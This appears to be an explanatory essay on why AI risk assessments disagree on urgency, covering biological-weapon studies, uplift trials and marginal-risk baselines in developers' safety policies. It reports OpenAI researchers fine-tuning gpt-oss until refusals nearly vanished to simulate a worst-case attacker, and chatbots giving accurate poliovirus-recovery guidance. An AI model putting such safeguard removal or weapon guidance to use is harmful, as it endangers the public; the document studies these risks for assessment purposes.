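# Why experts reading similar evidence disagree about how urgent AI risks are

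## How a risk assessment turns evidence into urgency

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), expert committees, research institutes and forecasters publish assessments of the technology's risks, from its use in biological weapons and cyberattacks to job losses and loss of human control. Many of them read the same studies but disagree about how soon and how strongly anyone should act. By late 2025, for instance, researchers had found no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes some economists who expect new jobs to offset the losses and others who think automation could cut employment and wages significantly.

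A risk assessment is a documented judgment of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how sure the assessor is. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes it from risk management, the continuous process by which an organization identifies and handles all its risks. Assessment is one part of that process. Deciding whether and when to act is a further step, and much of the disagreement about AI arises between the assessment and that decision.

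### Hazard, risk and urgency

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition of risk from an international standard on product safety. A chatbot that can write working malware is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on who wants malware, whether they could get it elsewhere, and what they would attack with it.

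Khlaaf's example of a hazard is a language model whose output harms or benefits some groups of people disproportionately. In the matching risk entry, the severity is "critical", because the output could contribute to injuries to several people, and the likelihood is between one in a thousand and one in ten. That range spans a factor of a hundred, so two assessors can give the hazard the same rating while holding very different views of how likely it is.

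Much of what AI developers publish concerns hazards. They measure what a model can do, and their safety frameworks tie precautions to levels of capability. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, because it leaves out who would use the capability, against whom, and how that would lead to harm.

Urgency is how much society loses by acting later instead of now, so a smaller risk can be more urgent than a larger one. Suppose one risk does 100 units of harm every year, and a countermeasure would end it whenever a government introduced it. Another does 1 unit of harm this year and doubles annually, and only a countermeasure introduced this year can stop it. Waiting a year allows 100 units of harm from the first risk, but 1,023 units over ten years from the second. The deadline matters more here than the growth, because if the second countermeasure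 would work just as well next year, waiting would add only 1 unit of harm.

Climate assessors have built this distinction into their methods. The European Environment Agency (2024) identified 36 climate risks with potentially severe consequences for Europe, and it considered lead times and policy readiness as well as severity. In its account of that assessment, Wageningen University & Research explains that some risks that are not yet critical may already call for urgent action, because many protective measures take a long time to put in place. For the UK's fourth national climate assessment, experts used the step-by-step method in UK Climate Risk's *Chapter 1* to score the urgency of each risk. The assessment covers magnitude and urgency separately, and Highland Council points to a new top category for each.

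AI risk analysis gives less attention to the effects of delay. The risk matrix, one of the methods Bengio and colleagues tabulate, is a chart that ranks risks for priority by likelihood and impact alone. A reader who wants to know how much harm a year's delay would do has to work it out separately.

### From observation to recommendation

An assessor begins with an observation, such as a score on a benchmark (a standardized test of AI performance), a recorded incident or the result of an experiment. Choosing what to measure already requires judgment. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) collected experts' views on AI and biology, and those experts described how hard it is to measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance at a task. Biological data are uncertain and vary from place to place, and much laboratory skill is learned by practice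 and hard to write down. These difficulties also make it harder to set a credible baseline for performance without the AI system. Even good measurements do not establish what happens outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world.

To get from the observation to a harm, the assessor needs a risk model, which lays out the causal steps between the two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI, 2025) sorts possible misuse by the actor, the target and the means of attack, then selects the combinations that seem most relevant, because nobody can model them all. This judgment has large consequences, because an omitted scenario adds nothing to the total risk estimate, however likely it is.

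The next step is to assign numbers, but for most AI harms there is little historical data to base them on. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. For one of them, the researchers used a modified Delphi process, in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI systems of a given ability would change each part of the attack, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and estimated again. Each expert also gave a range around the estimate. The researchers combined these ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from every range and records the spread of the totals.

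The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities (how many attackers there would be, how often each would try, how much damage they would do) than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. But the estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the experts agreed least about the most capable systems. When the researchers had large language models, the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, make the estimates instead, the totals were lower and the ranges narrower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They publish them so that critics can find the particular number they dispute, which is hard to do with an assessment that calls a risk "significant".

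A recommendation also requires a view of how much risk is acceptable. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. For AI, Touzet and colleagues treat the tolerable level of risk as a question for policymakers and the public that technical work cannot answer. Meanwhile, developers make their own decisions, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating these before a model is released. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed.

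### The main kinds of assessment

Few documents cover every step from evidence to urgency. An uplift study, for example, is a controlled trial in which some participants attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it without one, perhaps with ordinary internet access. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. A good trial measures this difference carefully but doesn't establish how many people would ever seriously attempt the task.

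A system card is a developer's own account of how it trained and tested a model, and it often accompanies a decision the company has already made. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The companies added these safeguards without first showing that the harm was probable. They were also judging their own products, and Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

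In forecasting surveys, organizers ask people directly for the probability of a defined event by a defined date. Respondents can give the same number for different reasons, or different numbers because they have different scenarios in mind.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a committee of scientists and other experts from all five UN regions, published its joint judgment in a *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel adds that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act on it. This second warning is more about urgency than about the size of any risk.

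An evidence synthesis gathers and weighs existing research. The main example here is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments mandated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30, with a secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The country panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. Between editions, the writers issue shorter updates. The first, *International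 AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025.

The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. It uses only evidence from before December 2025, and such evidence becomes outdated quickly. In the preceding year, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes to about half an hour, measured by how long the tasks take a human programmer. The report gives no specific policy recommendations, which makes it easier for many governments to support it, but governments that accept all its findings could still disagree about what to do in the near term.

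### One finding, several answers

For harms that somebody attempts on purpose, the simplest risk model is a product of three terms:

> expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

"Expected" means an average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. Murray and colleagues build their method on this product. In the cyber scenarios, they split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker. They do not claim that the method suits diffuse harms such as labor market disruption, where there are no attempts to count.

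Suppose researchers run a sound trial and find that access to an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and nobody disputes the result. If attackers would otherwise still have a 1% chance, the number of successes the system adds is 1% of the number of attempts.

| What the assessor assumes | Calculation | Successes the AI system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts a year, counted over one year | 10 × 1% | 0.1 |
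| One attempt a year, counted over one year | 1 × 1% | 0.01 |
| Ten attempts a year, but other available models already give the same help | 10 × 0% | 0 |
| Ten attempts a year, counted over ten years | 100 × 1% | 1 |

The trial supports all four answers. Someone who thinks attackers are rare will report a tenth of the harm that a colleague reports. Someone who compares the system with its competitors, rather than with a world without AI, will report none. Each can cite the trial accurately and truthfully say either that the system doubles the chance of success or that it adds one percentage point.

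The last term in the product can outweigh the others. If a success is a theft of $1 million, the 0.1 in the top row amounts to $100,000 a year. If it is a disaster costing $10 billion, the same 0.1 amounts to $1 billion a year. A hundred attempts over ten years would bring one success on average without the AI system and two with it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from about 63% to about 87%. An insurer adding up thefts can use the averages, but the chance of at least one success is more useful for assessing a harm that must never happen even once.

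The trial also doesn't measure how AI changes the factors it held fixed, such as the number of attempts. Suppose the AI system also leads more people to try, so that attempts rise from ten a year to twenty. Expected successes then rise from 0.1 a year (ten attempts at 1%) to 0.4 (twenty at 2%), an increase of 0.3 rather than the 0.1 suggested by the trial alone. In seven of the nine cyber scenarios of Murray and colleagues, estimated risk with the AI of the time exceeded the baseline. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase, in proportions that varied by scenario.

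Even when experts agree on a row of the table, urgency also depends on whether a safeguard can be added later. Suppose everyone accepts ten attempts a year and no substitute for the system. If a developer runs the model on its own computers, adding a safeguard next year instead of this year adds 0.1 expected successes. A developer about to publish the model's parameters for anyone to download won't be able to recall them. If only a safeguard added before release would work, waiting until next year adds the whole decade's figure, one expected success.

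## Which AI systems are being assessed

The trial in that example concerned a single, known AI system. Published assessments are harder to compare because they may cover different kinds of systems. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by an expert committee advising the US government, found that no available AI tool trained on biological data could design a new virus. Nine months later, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey argued that AI models could already guide a motivated person in developing biological weapons. They had tested general-purpose chatbots, which the committee had left out of its study, so the two conclusions don't directly contradict each other.

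### What scope covers

The scope of an assessment is the set of AI systems, safeguards and harms it counts. In biology, the type of system matters a great deal. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguished chatbots from biological design tools in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a commentary on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), and someone planning harm might use one to gather information. A biological design tool is a specialized model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences. Scientists use AlphaFold, for example, to predict a protein's structure from its sequence.

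The two types tend to change risk in different ways. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes lowering the barriers to entry, which lets less skilled people do what experts can already do, from raising the ceiling of harm, which lets experts do something new. An LLM that explains existing methods mainly lowers barriers, so it increases the number of attempts and their chance of success. A design tool that helped an expert make a more dangerous agent would increase the harm per success. Many advanced design tools take considerable expertise to operate, so on their own they help few people.

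Which systems an assessment covers also depends on when it was done. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described substantial advances by general-purpose models in tests of biological weapons expertise, all within the eight months since an interim report in May 2024. A finding about "LLMs" therefore means little unless the reader knows which models it covers.

Assessments also differ in whether they test a model with its safeguards on. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters that block some answers. An assessor who leaves these safeguards on learns what an ordinary user would get, while one who removes them learns what the model could do for someone who had defeated them. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed protein binders (molecules that attach to a chosen target) for 14 targets, an important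 step in developing drugs. But Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the company doesn't offer protein design to general users of its most capable model. An assessment of that model could truthfully report either that it designs proteins or that the public can't use it to do so.

Finally, the assessor decides which harms count. A study confined to pandemics would cover a contagious virus but leave out a toxin that kills only the people exposed to it. Studies also stop at different stages. Some researchers judge a written plan, others a digital design, and others whether anyone could produce the organism.

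### Tools that design molecules and organisms

The executive order called for the National Academies study, which the US Department of Defense sponsored. The committee covered AI tools trained on biological data, including LLMs trained or fine-tuned on such data. It excluded general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, though it considered how they might one day help operate biological tools.

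Its members reviewed published research and heard from experts, including at three public meetings between August and October 2024. They used no classified information, and they describe their report as a study of capabilities that is "not intended to be a threat assessment". They say a full risk assessment would also use a framework that the National Academies published in 2018, which covers how usable a technology is, how usable its product would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how well society could limit the damage.

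The committee examined three harmful applications, in order of biological complexity:

- **Designing biomolecules such as toxins.** Available tools could already do this, but the committee expected any resulting threat to remain local.
- **Modifying existing pathogens to make them more virulent.** Tools might predict some specific features related to virulence. Too little data existed to model the whole, which depends on networks of interactions and on evolutionary pressures.
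- **Designing a virus from scratch.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no datasets that could train one. It also judged that developments leading to this capability would bring the largest increase in pandemic risk from AI.

The committee found that AI helps scientists most when they are generating ideas and designs. Someone still has to make and test the designed molecule or organism, and biological tools do not necessarily make that easier, though automated laboratories may in future.

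These findings cover the tools available by March 2025, and the one on viruses is the most likely to become outdated. By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was describing a model trained on genomic data that supports biological design at the scale of whole genomes. Such a model may still be unable to design a working human virus, but a reader in late 2026 can't use the committee's finding to rule out that it could.

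The committee mostly recommended expanding research and resources. It asked federal agencies to fund research on infectious agents, disease surveillance, AI-designed vaccines and treatments, and large public datasets for training biological models. It also wanted more research on screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a digital design does no harm until someone produces it. Finally, it proposed an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies watch for particular datasets and capabilities and reassess the risk when they appear.

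### Chatbots that guide a person

Brent and McKelvey had a different worry. They mainly dispute an assumption in many safety assessments, that a chatbot cannot help anyone overcome the barrier of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to write down. They think this assumption creates a false sense of security. RAND's summary of their paper lists no commissioning body, and the paper belongs to a series called "expert insights", which presents "perspectives on timely policy issues".

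Brent and McKelvey base part of their argument on a 2011 case in which a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal scientific training carried out a series of difficult chemical syntheses and built a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary by a University of Virginia author, he relied heavily on online sources, kept records and worked through unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They use his case, together with past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, to identify "elements of success" that a language model can put into words.

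They then held dialogues with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their test case was recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and they consider this case applicable to other viruses. They report that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance.

A dialogue shows what a model can explain, but not whether a beginner could follow the explanation at a laboratory bench. Other researchers have since tested that in trials with novices. The bomb-maker's case proves that one untrained person succeeded at a hard technical task, but we can't learn from it how many people tried something comparable and failed. It also concerns chemistry, where the materials do not have to be kept alive.

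Brent and McKelvey recommend better benchmarks, based on the steps a real project requires. Developers could use these to assess models and train them to be safer before release. In the June 2025 version, Brent and McKelvey added that it might already be too late to put such benchmarks to meaningful use. According to RAND's milder summary of the December version, benchmarks might help, but avoiding catastrophe may still require broader interventions, including controls on who can use the most powerful models.

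### Where the findings conflict

Set side by side, most of the statements in the two reports are compatible.

| The committee on biological tools | The RAND authors on chatbots | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| No available tool can design a virus from scratch | Chatbots can explain how to recover a known virus | Yes. The systems differ, and so do the viruses |
| Biological tools do not necessarily make physical production easier | Chatbots can supply practical guidance on production | Yes. The systems differ |
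| Physical production remains a significant barrier | Assessors should stop presuming that tacit knowledge is required | Only in part |
| The study covers capabilities and is not a threat assessment | Current models increase the risk of biological weapons | Yes. One is a claim about tools, the other about risk |

The committee's introduction supports the reading in the first row. There, the committee points out that people could use a wide range of existing pathogens and toxins for harm without further engineering. The limits of design tools are reassuring about new viruses, but the committee did not present them as reassurance about existing ones.

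The conflict in the third row is harder to resolve. The committee calls production a barrier without limiting the claim to people working without a chatbot. Production requires equipment, materials, money and time as well as skill, so Brent and McKelvey could be right about skill while the committee was right about the barrier as a whole. They would still disagree about how high the barrier is for someone who has the equipment but lacks the experience. Extending either study to cover the other's AI systems would not settle this, because the disagreement is about laboratory work.

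Assessments that cover both LLMs and biological tools also differ. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Hooker and colleagues reviewed research on LLMs as sources of information and on biological tools as designers of new agents. They found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that neither type of system posed an immediate risk. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk. It argues that LLMs and open-source biological tools can substitute for know-how that once took decades of experience to acquire. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the most immediate risk could still be modest. But the Belfer Center agrees with Brent and McKelvey that AI can replace experience, and a difference in scope doesn't explain why.

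Separate assessments can also miss a risk that arises only when people combine the systems. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with software. Many agents scored at or near 80% when asked to pick a suitable biological tool for a given function, though they did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario. They could also operate two such tools, but not reliably. An agent that improves at this work would let a beginner use tools that now require an expert. The committee's finding about the tools would still be correct, and a finding that the chatbot provides no new information might be too, but a person using both could do more than either finding implies. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and tools together for this reason.

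The distinction between systems matters less for some policies. Making a newly designed virus or a copy of a known one may require synthetic DNA, so screening DNA orders could obstruct users of either kind of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a US policy of November 5, 2026 that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify customers and check the sequences ordered. These duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Someone who accepted only one of the two 2025 reports could support this policy. A restriction on chatbots would be harder to justify from the committee's findings, because the committee didn't study chatbots.

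### Two RAND studies, two years apart

RAND's own papers also seem to disagree. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reported that LLMs made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. By the end of 2025, RAND had published a paper whose title says that AI models increase the risk.

The 2024 study was a red-team exercise, in which researchers act as attackers. Mouton and colleagues wrote four fictional scenarios and gave each to three teams of three people. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two LLMs. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The overall score was the square root of the product of the two feasibility scores (their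 geometric mean), which favors balanced plans because an attack fails if either part is unworkable. A plan scoring 3 on both received a 3, while one scoring 5 and 1 received a 2.2.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with an LLM averaged 3.30. If access to an LLM made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans counted as satisfactory.

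With only 12 teams, though, the exercise could detect a difference of about one point, so it could have missed a real improvement of half a point. Confirming a difference as small as 0.22 would have taken a sample ten times larger. The people on a team also seemed to matter more than the software. Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with LLM access. Two had little experience of biology or LLMs and came last and third from last among all 15 teams. The other, whose members knew LLMs very well, came first with 5.24, but its plan skipped the formal scoring discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute that team's result to diligent reading of academic papers rather than to the model. They write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

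The models are the most obvious of at least three things that changed between this study and the 2025 paper. Mouton and colleagues tested two LLMs available in the summer of 2023, with safeguards on, and one refused so many detailed questions that its teams used ordinary web searches instead. Brent and McKelvey used models released in 2024. Models have improved further, and in June 2026 Lee and colleagues wrote that the leading LLMs matched or outperformed human experts in specialized areas such as troubleshooting virology experiments. Better models are therefore a plausible reason for greater concern.

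The method changed as well. The 2024 researchers tested whether an LLM gave users an advantage over the internet alone, and the 2025 researchers tested whether its guidance was accurate. A model that correctly repeated what anyone could find online would show no advantage by the 2024 method but do well by the 2025 one. The studies also covered different stages of an attack. The 2024 exercise ended with a written plan, while the 2025 dialogues concerned the laboratory work, which Mouton and colleagues expected to be harder than the planning.

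The two papers also have no authors in common. Whether tacit knowledge is a real obstacle is partly a matter of judgment, and Brent and McKelvey set out to argue that assessors had overrated it. Because the models, method and authors all changed together, readers cannot tell from the two papers how much each contributed. Repeating the 2024 exercise with the 2024 models, or the 2025 dialogues with the 2023 models, would have isolated the effect of the models.

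Neither the 2024 study nor the 2025 paper is a statement of RAND's institutional position, so it is also misleading to say that RAND changed its mind. RAND funded the 2024 study from gifts and its own income, and the study went through peer review and RAND's quality checks, but its three authors take sole responsibility for any errors. The 2025 paper presents its authors' perspective, and RAND's summary attributes the arguments to them.

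RAND's more recent work doesn't take a single position either. In August 2026 it published nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, covering both general-purpose models and biological tools. The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra also co-wrote the June 2026 study of LLM agents. The August plan is more cautious about data than the National Academies committee, which wanted agencies to make datasets for training biological models public. Guerra wants to limit the most easily misused ones to legitimate scientists. Both are discussing biological data and the tools trained on it, so here they differ on policy.

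### Who chooses the scope

A skeptic might object that assessors can choose a scope to fit the conclusion they want. They could reassure readers by studying only tools that cannot yet cause the worst harms, or alarm them by picking a test case that chatbots handle well.

Often, though, whoever commissions an assessment sets its scope before the assessors begin. The 2023 executive order divided the work on biology between two bodies. According to CSET, the Department of Homeland Security was to report on how AI could increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and which types of model posed the biggest risks. The National Academies were to study generative AI trained on biological data. A committee that leaves out chatbots may therefore be following its assignment rather than hiding them.

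The National Academies statement of task gave the committee some choice about which systems to assess. It covers the ways in which AI can increase biosecurity risks, "including risks from generative AI trained on biological data", so the committee could also have examined general-purpose models, but it decided not to. However, the committee added smaller-scale threats to a task that was only about epidemics and pandemics. That brought in the finding that existing tools can already redesign toxins, which a committee aiming to reassure readers would have had little reason to add.

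As far as is known, Brent and McKelvey chose the models and test case themselves, so it is reasonable to ask whether other choices would have given the same result. If someone else had commissioned the work and set the question, that concern would not have disappeared entirely, because whoever writes the question can also leave things out.

Readers can lose track of an assessment's scope even when nobody chose that scope to mislead them. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the news release announcing the committee's report, accurately attributes the findings on viruses and toxins to "AI-enabled biological tools" but doesn't mention that the committee had excluded chatbots. Someone who knows AI mainly through ChatGPT could easily take the release as a judgment about ChatGPT.

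## What the risk is compared with

Two assessors can test the same chatbot with the same safeguards and report different risks because one compares it with a search engine and the other with the chatbots already on the market. Each estimates how much more an attacker could do with the chatbot than with the alternative. As rival chatbots improve, the second assessor's estimate shrinks, even though the attacker is no less dangerous.

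Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to a stated baseline, which is the situation without that system. Absolute risk is the total risk of a harm from all causes. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, observe that the leading developers increasingly assess marginal risk. They think this is generally sensible, but they worry about using a competitor's model as the baseline.

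### Five baselines

The simplest baseline is a person working without AI or the internet. A more realistic one is a person with internet search. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that most assessments of weapons and cyber risks use this second baseline, openly or by implication. Laboratory trials with novices often give the control group internet access too. An assessor can also compare a new model with the AI available at a fixed date, such as 2023. A fourth option is the developer's own previous model, which the UK's AI Security Institute used in 2024 when it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last is whatever competitors currently offer.

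Suppose a novice who uses a new model has a 2.4% chance of completing some harmful project. With invented but plausible figures for the alternatives, the marginal risk looks like this:

| Baseline | Chance of success on that baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet | 0.4% | 2.0 percentage points |
| Internet search | 1.0% | 1.4 points |
| AI models of 2023 | 1.2% | 1.2 points |
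| The developer's previous model | 2.0% | 0.4 points |
| The best competing model today | 2.3% | 0.1 points |

Every row describes the same model and the same novice. A critic could report that the model makes success six times as likely, the developer could report that it adds a tenth of a percentage point, and both would be right. A ratio alone doesn't show how likely success was without the model. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, see a case for using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing risk, but they want assessors to state the increase in absolute terms.

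### What company policies compare with

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts these options into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The name "pre-AI" is a little misleading, since ChatGPT already existed in 2023. The important difference is that a pre-AI baseline stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline rises whenever anyone releases a more dangerous model. A developer's own previous model doesn't fit neatly into either type, but as a baseline it also changes with each release.

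Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. Williams and colleagues looked for one baseline, competitors' models, and found that at least six of the thirteen organizations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 referred to it explicitly or implicitly.

Some companies define their baselines loosely. Amazon's thresholds concern help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". A rival's chatbot is arguably an existing tool, so this baseline may or may not include other AI models. Microsoft's baseline is clearer and includes "currently available open-weights models". Meta counts a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test has the odd result that if two companies release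 models that are each sufficient for the catastrophe, neither model is critical, because the catastrophe could occur with the other one.

Three other companies have rules under which a competitor's conduct can change their own safeguards:

- **Anthropic** first allowed for this in 2023, but only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Since October 2024 its policy has been broader. If another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
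- **OpenAI** added a similar rule in April 2025. It must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.
- **Google DeepMind** wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that line in September but may still relax the security around a model if publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security.

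None of the frameworks explains how a company would find out what a competitor's model can do or how well its safeguards work. This is hard even for a company's own models. For example, in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

Other industries also compare new systems with old ones. European transport regulators apply a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the stable baselines in established safety-critical industries with those in AI, which vary and shift. GAMAB also allows no increase in risk, whereas an AI developer who calls a marginal risk "small" is allowing some.

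### How small increases add up

Imagine that a regulator, or a developer's own policy, permits any release that adds no more than 25% to the risk posed by the models already available. Each new model adds 20%, so each one passes. If the risk starts at 1, it rises to 1.2 after the first release, then to 1.44, 1.73, 2.07 and finally 2.49 after the fifth:

> 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5

Together, five models have raised the risk by 149% without any of them failing the test, although a single model that raised it that much would have failed. After 13 such releases, the risk would be more than ten times its original level. If several developers take turns releasing the models, each can truthfully say that it never added more than 20%.

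With a fixed baseline, the same 25% limit would have stopped the second release, which takes the total increase to 44%. But once five models are available, a fixed baseline would also block a sixth that adds no further risk, which would protect nobody. An assessor can avoid choosing between these two mistakes by reporting the increase against both baselines. Alaga and Chen ask developers at least to state which type of baseline they use, to be more open about risk factors, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

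The example assumes that society's defenses stay the same, but better screening or faster vaccine production could offset some of the growth. The example also leaves out the size of the initial risk. An annual risk that grows from one in a million to 2.5 in a million may not trouble anyone, while one that grows from 4% to 10% would.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company investigated before the release. The first was whether an attacker could train the larger model further until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High capability in biology means giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" in creating known biological threats, so this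 question involves a comparison with what novices could do otherwise. The second was whether releasing the larger model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which involves a comparison with other open models.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

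They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already judged below High capability. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of four internal biology tests and below it on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field.

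For the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained version was generally the best at biology. In the SecureBio tests it beat DeepSeek, with browsing, by about three to five points. But the closest match to the other models was gpt-oss as released and without browsing, and on most tests some open model scored at or near that version's level. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of release to be small, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

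This comparison overestimated how far gpt-oss surpassed rival models, because the researchers did not retrain those models to do harm and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. But it may also have understated the risk from gpt-oss, because it compared models only by their test scores. An attacker might prefer a model that scores no higher but is easier to retrain or makes fewer mistakes.

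Each developer in the 20% example would also report that its model is slightly better than its open competitors. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push capabilities to high or critical levels without any clear jump, and they urge developers to consider absolute risk as well. They think even small open models might reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace.

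Wallace and colleagues say they put more weight on marginal risk than in earlier OpenAI releases because nobody can recall an open model. This has some logic, since the rival models are permanent too and an attacker will still have them whatever OpenAI does. Raman and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that a developer must not justify an open release by comparing it with earlier ones. If no release can be undone, the baseline can only rise, and they expect risk to grow exponentially under such a rule. Their argument is about what happens if everybody reasons that way, rather than whether one more release does much harm.

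### The argument over marginal risk

The case for marginal risk is that a decision should depend on what it would change. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, a developer who withholds its own deprives legitimate users and may not prevent any attacks. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so estimates of their absolute probability are poor, but researchers can compare two models by giving them the same test. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar practical argument about organizations that want to replace an existing process with AI. An organization may never learn the true error rate of either the process or the AI, but it can still compare the two.

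This reasoning works only if the rival model is a substitute. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say this requires that attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a terrorist might have a famous chatbot on their phone but never have heard of the most dangerous open model.

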